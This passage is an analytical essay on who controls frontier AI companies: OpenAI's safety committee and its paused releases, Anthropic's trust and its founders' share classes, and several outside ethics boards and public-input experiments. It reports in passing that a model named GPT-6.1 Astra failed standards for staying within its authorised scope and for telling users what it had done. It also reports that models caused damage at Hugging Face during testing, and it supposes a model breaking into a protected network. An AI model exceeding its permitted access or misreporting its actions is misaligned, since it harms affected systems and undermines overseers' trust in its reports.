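OpenAI then paused some model development for two weeks, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its internal risk framework. At that level a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI added safeguards and began releasing Astra to selected customers two days later. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI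 scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, it temporarily halted training of some of its most advanced models later that month. It then decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

The public explanations of these decisions came from managers. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In the reported statement, Jain mentioned neither the committee nor the Foundation.

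OpenAI described the process in more detail on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It wrote that "we" were pausing training and holding back models when necessary, and that models now needed a safety review before moving to the next stage. The company's decisions "may be" reviewed with its internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. This wording allows for a committee role but does not show that the committee ordered, approved or discussed any particular pause.

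On the public record, management stopped the training and shelved the model, but the committee's part in either decision is unclear because three explanations would have looked the same from outside. The committee might have demanded both pauses in private. Management might also have acted because it expected the committee to stop the release anyway, in which case the committee had real power without using it. Or management might have done the same without any committee, since another incident like the one at Hugging Face could have driven away customers and brought lawsuits.

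An overseer's power is easiest to see when it disagrees with management. In 2023 the directors openly disagreed with the chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost. In the autumn of 2026 Altman supported calls for the industry to slow down, so he and the committee may have had little to disagree about. A stronger test would come if Altman wanted to release a model and the committee refused. The company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and if that report listed every measure the committee had required, readers could see whether this had happened.

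The July incident also showed that the committee's best-known power, halting a release, can come too late. It would not have protected Hugging Face, because the models did the damage during testing. The California agreement also gives the committee oversight of model development and an approval right that could reasonably cover a dangerous training run. But the attorneys general spelled out the power over releases, and a training run might finish before a dispute over whether the committee could stop it was settled.

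### What a stock market listing could change

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted the documents for a share listing. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* dates the submission to 22 May, four days after the Musk verdict. In September Altman ruled out a listing before 2027, saying the company was concentrating on safety. The voting terms for new shareholders are not public, but OpenAI would have to publish its registration statement at least 15 days before promoting the shares to investors.

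The existing conditions would limit those terms. OpenAI could not create most new kinds of share with a vote for directors without the Foundation's written consent, though the agreement exempts additional shares of an existing class, Class B. As long as the Foundation kept its sole power to elect directors, a bidder could buy every share on the market and still not choose the board, so the takeover in Hart and Zingales's example would fail.

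A public listing would also change the staff's position. Mint reports that OpenAI planned to let employees sell shares in 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, partly to relieve pressure from people who had waited years for cash. Employees who can sell at any time depend less on one deal than they did in November 2023. They would also see by the next day how the share price had moved after each safety decision.

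The OpenAI Foundation pays for its charitable work from its stake in the company, so it would lose money if a decision by its committee lowered the share price. OpenAI raised money in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to SmartAsset. If the Foundation still owned 26% of the company, a 10% fall in the share price would reduce the value of its stake by about $32 billion.

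## Who controls Anthropic: its trust, its founders or its shareholders?

Anthropic's seven founders, who had all worked at OpenAI, started it as a company with investors in 2021, whereas OpenAI began as a charity and took on investors later. In 2023, the founders gave an outside trust a growing say over Anthropic's board. When the company listed its shares in November 2026, the founders also took a majority of the general shareholder vote.

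### What the lawyers designed in 2023

According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company created the trust because of externalities, the good and bad effects of a deal on people who took no part in it. For example, a hospital that criminals attack with an Anthropic model cannot bargain with the company over price and terms as a customer can. Anthropic's directors could consider the hospital's interests but answered only to shareholders, so the company wanted a majority of the board to answer to the trust as well.

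Anthropic's trust has five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman set out the trust's rules in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, having helped to draft them as the company's outside lawyers. Trustees serve one-year terms, so their colleagues regularly decide whether to keep them. The company chose the first five, and the sitting trustees choose their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive.

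The trustees hold special Class T shares that at first let them elect one of five directors, then two, then three. Each increase came on a fixed date or once the company had raised a certain amount of money, whichever was earlier. The last increase was due by May 2027 but came in November 2024 because Anthropic raised money so quickly. The board later grew to seven, with four seats for the trust.

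Trustees may ask the company for any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse in order to protect confidential customer information, or when the effort would far outweigh the benefit. The trustees could therefore ask for the results of a failed safety test, but only if someone had told them about it. They also received five days' notice of certain major transactions but, as Fried and Reiter point out, could not veto them.

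The lawyers also made it possible to undo the trust. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise over time. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" because it regarded the trust as an experiment that might need correcting.

### Late appointments and an early departure

The trust was slow to use its powers. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* points out that the trust had planned to elect its first director in September 2023 but did not announce its choice, the software executive Jay Kreps, until May 2024. By then two of the original trustees had left, and a commenter on the LessWrong copy of the article complained that the trust had replaced neither.

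OpenAI's crisis happened during the delay. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. The trust could hardly have caused such a crisis in November 2023, because it had not yet elected any directors.

In May 2025 the trust appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, to Anthropic's board, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). By April 2026 all four of the trust's board seats were full, and Fried and Reiter list their holders as Hastings; Kreps; Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis; and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders. An Anthropic executive therefore held one of the seats meant to make the board answer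 to outsiders.

The trust changed just as much. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had become a trustee. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reports that he left seven months later to become the company's chief global affairs officer, which reduced the trust to three members. Nothing suggests that he did anything improper as a trustee, but a trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers.

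The physicist Christopher Stubbs joined the trust in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. He apparently became one of four trustees, alongside Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health and chairs the trust. Anthropic filed its prospectus five days after Stubbs joined.

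### Five classes of share

The company went public with five classes of common stock, which Financial Express describes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, one vote per share, together 49.9% of the votes |
| F (one share) | The Founder LLC, a company made up of the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
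| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing the directors who make up a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, with certain legal exceptions |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |

General matters include shareholder proposals and electing the directors the trust does not choose. Class F, T and E shares carry votes but no claim on profits.

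*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also names the New York Times as a model. Unlike the ten-vote shares at Meta and SpaceX, Anthropic's Class F share will keep its full voting weight when the company issues new stock, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

The founders also own Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's personal holding at 1.6% of all votes after the listing. The seven holdings total about 11%, which brings the founders to about 61% of the general vote if they agree.

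Each founder has one vote in the Founder LLC. The Straits Times reports that a founder can lose that vote by quitting, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. The Class F share starts to lapse once two or fewer founders or their successors remain. Since successors count, the arrangement could outlast the founders' careers.

Amazon and Google may have little say in Anthropic, even though each owned more than $100 billion of it at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal. Any Class N shares they hold carry no general vote. Those shares usually convert to Class A when an unrelated buyer acquires them, so the buyer would gain votes that Amazon or Google could not cast. Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic’s Cap Table* reports that no venture capital firm owned more than 2%, and that Anthropic told investors it wanted to keep it that way so that no single one had outsized control.

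### Does the trust elect three directors or four?

The Straits Times and The Tech Portal report that the trust elects four of the seven directors. An Associated Press article published by Boston 25 News shortly before the listing says instead that the trust elects three by itself and the other shareholders elect three, with the founders' 50.1% deciding the result. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which AP expects the founders to control.

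Both counts can be right. The trust formally has four seats, a majority, but it needs permission to fill or empty one of them. The passage AP quotes from the prospectus fits this reading, because in it the trust only "generally has the authority" to elect and remove these directors. AP's account is also more specific than the other two, and The Straits Times relied on an earlier draft of the prospectus. In a dispute between the trust and the founders, it is therefore more useful to count three seats for each side and one that needs the agreement of both.

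Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, treats the company as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of the board. Controlled companies need not fill their nominating committees with independent directors, and KSL reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its committee. The trust's formal majority therefore allows a founder to help decide who holds the seat on which that majority depends.

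### If the trust wanted to remove the chief executive

If Dario Amodei released the model that failed its safety test and the trustees wanted to dismiss him, they would have to act through the board. A dismissal needs four votes if all seven directors take part.

| Directors | Who chose them | Likely vote |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The trust alone | For dismissal |
| One | The trust, with the committee's consent | Uncertain |
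| Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and one other | The founders and Class A shareholders | Against |

The trust can replace any of its own three directors who hesitates, but not the seventh director, who therefore decides the matter. That director has as much power as either group of three, as measured by the Banzhaf index.

The result could change if the Amodeis stayed out of a vote about one of them. Only five directors would then take part, and the trust's three would outvote the other two if the company's rules required only a majority of those present. A founder who expected to lose this way would have a reason to attend.

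Dismissing Amodei as chief executive would not remove him from the board, because the trust did not elect him. Unless the company had removed him for cause, he might also keep his vote in the Founder LLC. He and the other founders could then try to win a second way, by attacking the trust.

### If the founders wanted to abolish the trust

Before the listing, the founders alone could not have changed the trust's powers. AI Lab Watch obtained Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware and published the thresholds for such a change. From November 2025, stockholders could change the trust's powers in either of two ways.

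| Route | Votes required |
|---|---|
| By group | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the earliest investors' preferred stock (Series A) and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |
| All together | 85% of all votes, not counting the trust's |

The charter also required the consent of 75% of the directors. That meant six on a board of seven, so at least three of the trust's four directors had to agree. AI Lab Watch warned that this requirement protected the charter but perhaps not the trust agreement, a separate document that the public could not see.

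Investors probably could not have used the failsafe without the founders, although Fried and Reiter, who call it a "kill switch", describe it as a power of investors over the trustees. If the seven founders held equal amounts of common stock, six of them would have had to agree for the route by group to work. Just before the offering, they also held about 25% of Class A shares. If votes had been divided in roughly the same way earlier, the other shareholders would have needed at least three founders to reach 85%.

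If thezvi is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, some form of override survived the listing. The old formula for it probably changed, because it counted the votes of preferred stock separately, and companies normally convert preferred stock into common stock when they list. KSL reports that the company has planned for the disappearance of the trust's share, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

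On thezvi's reading, the founders would first use the Class F share, which any four of them can direct. They would then need the staff's support, probably through Class E, since it gives employees votes on a few matters and no money. His summary does not give the percentage of staff votes required. The staff vote would decide the change unless the company also kept a rule requiring 75% of directors to consent, in which case the trust's three directors could still block it.

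In 2023, OpenAI's board gave way only after most of the staff threatened to quit, which could have wrecked the company. Anthropic's founders could get the same result through a shareholder vote. The staff might refuse to vote with them, particularly if the trust had acted over a danger the staff had seen for themselves. But many of the staff own shares, and they work for the founders, who would be asking for their votes.

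The change weakens Fried and Reiter's argument that the kill switch protects investors. When they wrote in May 2026, outside stockholders took part in any override. On thezvi's reading, the main check on the trustees is now a coalition of people who run or work for the company. If the trustees and founders agreed to give up a very profitable product, investors could no longer dismiss the trustees, even if they thought the decision was unreasonable.

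### If shareholders wanted a faster release

Suppose the company holds the failed model back for three months of retraining while a competitor launches, and every outside holder of Class A shares votes for a proposal to release the model at once. They have about 39% of the votes, so they lose. If three founders also voted their own shares for the proposal, it would have about 43% and would still lose, because the other four founders could direct the Class F share against it.

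Replacing directors would not work either. With their 50.1%, the founders decide who wins the three board seats on which the public can vote, and the public cannot vote on the trust's seats. Shareholders could sue, arguing that the board had struck the wrong balance between profit and the public interest. But Fried and Reiter explain that directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation win such a case if they were informed, had no personal interest in the decision, and reached a result that some sensible person might approve.

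Management therefore decides when to release the model, unless four directors overrule it. According to KSL, the members of the board's safety and risk committee at the time of the filing were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. KSL does not mention the committee having the power to halt a release, which OpenAI's equivalent committee has. Narasimhan and Liddell can ask for test results and warn the other five directors, but they need the support of at least two of those five to win a board vote.

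Outside investors' only remaining influence comes from their money. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. Only about $70 billion was due within a year, and the company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before it raised another $107 billion from the listing and a private sale of shares. Investors who disliked a three-month delay could do little about it in 2026. If the company has to raise several hundred billion dollars more, their views will matter even if their shares carry no votes.

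### Did the founders gain at everyone else's expense?

In a draft filing described by The Straits Times, Anthropic justifies the new structure by calling its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The founders had sold so much of the company to pay for computing that Dario Amodei owned only about 2%. Without special votes, a hostile buyer or a group of impatient funds might have won the seats that the trust did not fill. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus, according to UA.News, that the structure makes it harder to force a merger or remove directors.

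But protection from investors doesn't explain all of the changes. The table compares the arrangements Fried and Reiter described in spring 2026 with those in place at the listing.

| | Spring 2026 | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Directors the trust could choose alone | Four | Three |
| Directors chosen by preferred investors | One | None |
| Other directors | Two, chosen by holders of common stock | Three, whose election the founders can decide, and one who needs the consent of both sides |
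| Founders' special votes | None | 50.1% of the general vote |

The critics' charge is therefore largely correct, and part of what the founders gained came from the trust. The trustees filled the trust's fourth seat, so a hostile fund could not have captured it. Giving a committee that includes a founder a say over that seat protects the founders from the trustees.

The trust did gain something in return, because Daniela Amodei no longer takes up one of its seats. Both Amodeis now sit in seats that the founders and Class A shareholders fill. If the trustees give all their seats to outsiders, the board could have four outside directors chosen with the trust's involvement, one more than before. Power among the founders is also less concentrated than at Meta or SpaceX, since no founder can direct the Class F share without three others. Thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders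 have left.

Some doubts about the trust are older than the listing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders might be able to overrule the trust or use their right to "enforce" it against the trustees. The worry about enforcement has since faded. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later reported an independent person's claim, which it had not verified, that this right is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trust breaks its own rules. The worry about overruling was sound, though the founders turned out to matter more than ordinary stockholders.

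Investors had the opposite concern, that Anthropic might sacrifice too much profit. Newcomer reports that venture capital firms declined to back the company for years, partly because of its unusual structure. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the founders' and trust's decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". Experts told AP that the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society, so shareholders have no clear standard for judging what they have given up.

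Despite these warnings, Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the range of $70 to $78 that it had set days earlier, and sold about 980 million instead of 825 million. Buyers may have trusted the founders or assumed that the trust would rarely cost them anything, but the price doesn't show which.

### Whom do the trustees represent?

The trust's purpose includes serving the interests of everyone the company's conduct materially affects, but none of those people can choose or remove a trustee. Anthropic's board selected the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviews. It looked for thoughtfulness, strong character and a deep understanding of AI's risks and benefits. These are sensible qualities in a trustee, but the board judged them by its own view of the mission.

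The first trustees came from a fairly small professional circle. Two ran health and development charities, one ran a policy research organisation, and one had founded an AI safety research centre. The fifth led Effective Ventures US, a charity closely tied to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. They chose their successors after consulting the company. By late 2026 the trust had a wider range of knowledge, with a central banker, a physicist and a national security expert among its members. But all its known members had made their careers at the top of American institutions, and none had a mandate from hospital patients, foreign governments or Anthropic's own staff.

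Trustees with this kind of expertise can improve decisions without representing anyone. Bernanke may foresee a financial panic that an AI researcher would miss, but bank customers did not choose him and cannot remove him. thezvi thinks the trust looks set up for good corporate governance and not for AI safety, so even safety, the most distinctive part of the mission, may lack a strong advocate among the trustees. He also sees the prospectus as playing down how much the company would pay for safety.

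The trust therefore represents one mission, as people acceptable to the company understand it. Trustees have no shares to protect, so they are more independent of profit than most directors, but the directors they elect do not fully share that independence. Anthropic observed in its 2023 account of the trust that paying directors in stock ties them to shareholders' interests. Hastings, whom the trust appointed, has 9,410 shares in restricted stock units, worth about $780,000 at the offer price. A charitable fund he set up has also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more in shares, although he could not take that money back for himself.

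## Do advisory councils, public panels and open communities give outsiders a real say?

People affected by Anthropic's decisions cannot choose its trustees, and most AI companies offer outsiders less than a trust like Anthropic's. These companies keep every board seat and vote for themselves, and invite outsiders to give advice, judge particular cases or suggest how a model should behave. A few projects have instead let volunteers help build the model.

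### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on difficult questions about AI, such as the use of facial recognition. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight members, all chosen by Google. They included an economist, a philosopher, a former US deputy secretary of state, the head of a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council planned to meet four times that year and publish a summary of its discussions. It had no power to decide anything, and its members spoke only for themselves.

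Google employees soon campaigned against James's appointment. Inquirer's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019) reports that the drone executive's presence also revived worries about military uses of AI. One invitee declined within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*. On 4 April Google closed the council, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

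The protesting employees had no formal power over the council but still forced Google to end it, much as OpenAI's staff later reversed their board's decision. This gave them no say over facial recognition. Google kept all its powers and promised only to find other ways of hearing outside opinions.

### DeepMind's attempt to bind its owner

DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, tried to secure a much stronger check. Before the sale, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, according to 9to5Google, which drew on a profile in The Economist's 1843 magazine. The agreement reportedly gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind might create. The companies did not disclose the board's members, so outsiders could not judge its independence. The agreement was also weak in practice because, after the sale, Google controlled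 the company that would have had to enforce it against Google.

DeepMind's managers spent years seeking more independence. Their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. Fudzilla (2021) reports that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis told staff their work would be reviewed by an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives. The board included Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, who had moved to Google, and DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, was about to join it.

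Reviewers from inside a company can still be useful because they know whom to ask and can get information quickly. *How to design an AI ethics board* credits a separate internal committee at DeepMind with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. But management can disband an internal committee, and its members risk their careers if they oppose a project their employer wants.

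The dispute over DeepMind's independence returned in 2026, when Google agreed to let the US Department of War use its models. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* says the government can use them for essentially whatever it wants, including autonomous weapons, and argues that Hassabis had sold DeepMind on condition that nothing like this would happen. The full terms of the sale are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google broke a binding condition or DeepMind's leaders had only an unenforceable understanding.

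### Axon asks for advice and ignores it

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, chose the first members of its AI ethics board itself. They were experts in technology, policing and privacy. The board held two official meetings a year, and Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting attended.

The members who resigned from Axon's AI ethics board believed their advice had worked for a time. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they say they influenced Axon's decisions to keep facial recognition out of its products and to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. They say they also persuaded Axon to set up a group of community leaders to comment on its products. These are the members' own claims, but each describes something Axon did or stopped doing.

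In the spring of 2022, Axon's advisory board voted eight to four against a small trial of Taser-armed drones, which police would have used only where they might otherwise have fired a gun. A few weeks later, after mass shootings in Buffalo and in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a far larger plan to put armed drones in schools and other public places, surrounded by cameras streaming live video. Axon made the announcement despite the board's pleas to hold back, and broke its commitment to consult the board first.

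Nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned on 6 June. Only eight members had voted against the trial, so at least one of the nine had not opposed it, and the resignations were about more than whether Taser drones could ever be acceptable. Axon halted the project, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reports that Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, called it "unfortunate" that members had left before the company could address their technical questions.

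The resignations had more visible influence than the board's vote, though the plan had also alarmed people outside the company. Axon still bought a maker of military drones the following year, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). By then it had replaced the board with an advisory council, which comments on a limited number of products. By resigning, the members had used up their strongest threat and lost the chance to see the company's plans before the public did.

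### Binding rulings at Meta

Meta's Oversight Board gives outsiders real power over whether individual posts stay on Facebook or Instagram. Meta must comply with these rulings, according to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. The board's advice on Meta's rules is generally not binding, though Meta has to reply within 60 days. If Meta wrongly removes a nurse's post about a hospital, for example, the board can order Meta to restore it but can only recommend changing the rule that led to the mistake.

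MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that the board made more than 300 recommendations between 2020 and 2025 and that Meta implemented about 75% of them. That is a much better record than Google's council had. But the percentage gives the same weight to a clearer notice to users as to a change that would cost Meta money. If three quarters of the recommendations were cheap, Meta could reach 75% by implementing only those.

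Meta can also change its whole moderation system without the board's consent. In January 2025 it said it would replace professional fact-checking in the United States with Community Notes, which users write. When Meta then considered extending the notes to other countries, the board could only advise. It warned in March 2026 that a worldwide launch could cause harm in conflict zones, in repressive states and before elections (Jahangir, 2026, *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*).

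### What an ethics board could do

*How to design an AI ethics board* groups a company's choices under five questions: what the board should be responsible for, what legal form it should take, who should sit on it, how it should decide and whether its decisions should be binding, and what money and information it needs. The answers depend on one another. For example, a board that reviews every model needs more of its members' time than the two meetings a year that Axon held.

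Besides giving opinions on ethics, a board might review releases, order an outside test, check how the company manages risk, or receive complaints from staff. Suppose an engineer finds that a model can break into hospital networks, and her manager threatens to fire her if she reports it. A trusted board could take the evidence to the company's directors without going through that manager. But other teams may check less carefully if they expect the board to catch their mistakes.

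Only a board outside the company is likely to have binding powers, granted by contract. Meta's board has this form. Meta pays a trust, which funds a separate company that hires the board's members. Even then, the board cannot physically stop a release, and the worst legal consequence of ignoring it is paying damages for breach of contract. If a release would earn $2 billion and the damages are $500 million, the company still gains by going ahead.

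The contract could also let the company's directors override the ethics board by at least as large a majority as the board reached. If eight of twelve ethics board members voted to stop a release, at least five of seven directors would have to vote to override them. This would make the directors take open responsibility for the release, though it would not protect the public from directors who all wanted it.

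These proposals are based on reasoning and a few cases, not on a comparison of companies with and without ethics boards. According to the paper, such a board is one extra layer of defence, and many companies are likely to oppose a powerful one because it would reduce their own power.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked members of the public to write rules for a chatbot. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe was the first language model trained on principles the public supplied.

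The team recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company. The sample matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but the company's tools did not allow matching by race. The team excluded people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because participants in an earlier trial had struggled with the task.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. Each participant normally had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any. Together they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything that training could not achieve, such as a rule that the AI should report crimes.

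Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. One was nearly twice the size of the other, so a simple count would have favoured the larger group. The researchers instead scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The cutoff was a score of about 0.723. The table applies this rule to three imaginary statements.

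| Agreement in larger group | Agreement in smaller group | Agreement overall | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Included |
| 98% | 60% | 85% | 0.59 | Left out |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.81 | Included |

The first two statements have almost the same overall support, but the second fails because the smaller group is divided. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, and the third statement partly supports this objection. If disabled people made up a tenth of each group and all of them opposed a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still pass, because the score protects only the groups that the software finds.

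The researchers merged similar ideas and rewrote them as instructions for training. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using such principles. An AI system then compares pairs of answers, and its choices help train the final model.

Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. Everything else was the same, including the training data and the number of training steps, so any difference between the two models should have come from the principles.

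| Measure | Public's principles | Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Bias in nine social categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |

The human ratings use the Elo system from chess, with an existing Claude model set at zero. A gap of 22 points means that people would choose the higher-rated model about 53% of the time. The models differed only slightly on the last rating, and it is unclear which did better because the paper's discussion treats the rating as harmlessness but its results table labels it "harmfulness".

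About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, including for people with disabilities, and bias concerning disability fell by a comparatively large amount. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public's model declined political questions more often, so its answers matched those of Americans across the political spectrum less well, by two to three percentage points.

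None of these tests measured how faithfully the model followed the principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated whether a model trained this way follows specific principles in its constitution. The experiment also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. For example, if one principle is to be as helpful as possible and another is to avoid harm, the participants have not said which should prevail when someone asks how a computer virus works.

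The researchers also made many of the choices that shaped the result, including who could take part, which statements to remove and how many ideas to keep. They acknowledged these choices and published the anonymised votes, so others can check how much a different method would have changed the constitution.

### What the companies did with public input

In March 2024 Anthropic took one idea from the experiment into its commercial models, adding a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution and crediting the public exercise. Fortune (2026) reports that in January 2026 the company replaced that list of principles with a much longer document that explains its reasons and relies more on the model's judgement. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reports that Anthropic consulted outside experts and earlier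 versions of Claude while writing it, but does not mention another public vote.

In May 2023 OpenAI offered outside teams ten grants of $100,000 each to experiment with ways for the public to help decide what rules AI systems should follow. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. One winner used AI to guide small groups through video discussions, and another used a chatbot to ask people about the values behind their opinions. OpenAI said from the start that the results would not bind it. In January 2024 it announced a team to continue the work.

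OpenAI later asked the public about its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. It described pilot studies with around 1,000 people in an earlier revision of the Spec, and in August 2025 it published a study of about the same size. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that its participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and had to be able to read English. Each participant reviewed between five and twenty prompts, ranked four answers to each and gave reasons. A separate AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

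People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement on pairs of answers, that is less impressive than it sounds, because two random rankings would agree on half the pairs. OpenAI also chose the prompts. The disagreements were mostly about political or sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

Researchers and AI systems turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company changed its guidance on political content but did not adopt proposals to allow erotica or political messages tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for keeping the final decision. A participant who judges one political message may see no harm in it, while the company has to consider what happens if someone sends a million of them.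 But OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected their views, so they could not correct a misreading.

OpenAI decides what goes into its Model Spec. Any employee may propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI says many changes have come from public feedback, so members of the public can influence the text, but they have no vote on it and no right of appeal.

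### Volunteers who trained their own model

Participants in BigScience had a larger role because they built a model instead of commenting on one that a company had finished. The project grew out of talks in early 2021 between Hugging Face and the French public bodies responsible for Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris. More than 1,000 people signed up, many of them academic researchers. In July 2022 they released BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

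The volunteers formed about thirty working groups on subjects such as training data, model design, testing, and law and ethics. The groups had chairs and looked for consensus. An ethical charter gave them shared principles to appeal to when they disagreed. The group in charge of the model's design could settle some technical disputes more directly, by training small versions and comparing them.

One rule gave newcomers a clear way to change the model. Any three participants fluent in a language could add it to the list if they agreed to choose the sources and guide how the project processed them. This took a good deal of work, but it did not require the support of a majority of the project.

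The participants also shaped the terms of release. Anyone could download BLOOM, but its licence forbade certain uses, such as giving medical advice or predicting whether someone would commit a crime. The licence gave the project grounds to object to misuse, but the project could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

The partners that supplied the computer and the coordination had more power than any volunteer. France provided computing time worth about €3 million, and the time available limited the model's size. Hugging Face's staff did much of the engineering and kept the groups working together. Volunteers who disliked a decision could stop working, but only the computer's operators could extend or withdraw the project's time on it.

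Apertus, a Swiss model released in September 2025, is public in a different sense. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and published its weights, training methods and details of its data. Researchers at these institutions made the main decisions, so Apertus was less open to newcomers than BigScience. But it gave website owners a practical right they could use without joining the project. They could mark their pages as closed to AI training, and the developers removed those pages even from material they had already collected.

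Neither project competed with the largest companies for long. Volunteers cannot raise anything close to what Anthropic spends on computing. If a leading model needs a computer that only a few companies or governments can afford, whoever provides it can set conditions that volunteers cannot remove by consensus.

### Changing a model or stopping it

Outsiders can have a say over how a model behaves without having the power to decide whether it should exist. Suppose a public panel had written rules for the model that broke into a protected network in a safety test, including a rule never to attack a computer without permission. If the model broke that rule, the panel could not have required three months of retraining or prevented the launch. OpenAI's survey and Meta's Oversight Board would also have left the launch decision with management. An ethics board like Axon's could have voted against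 the launch, but the company could have gone ahead anyway.

BigScience came closer to sharing the decision about whether to build its model, because its volunteers could have refused to do the work. DeepMind's reported agreement would have gone further by giving an ethics board control of the finished system, but there is no public record of the board using that power.

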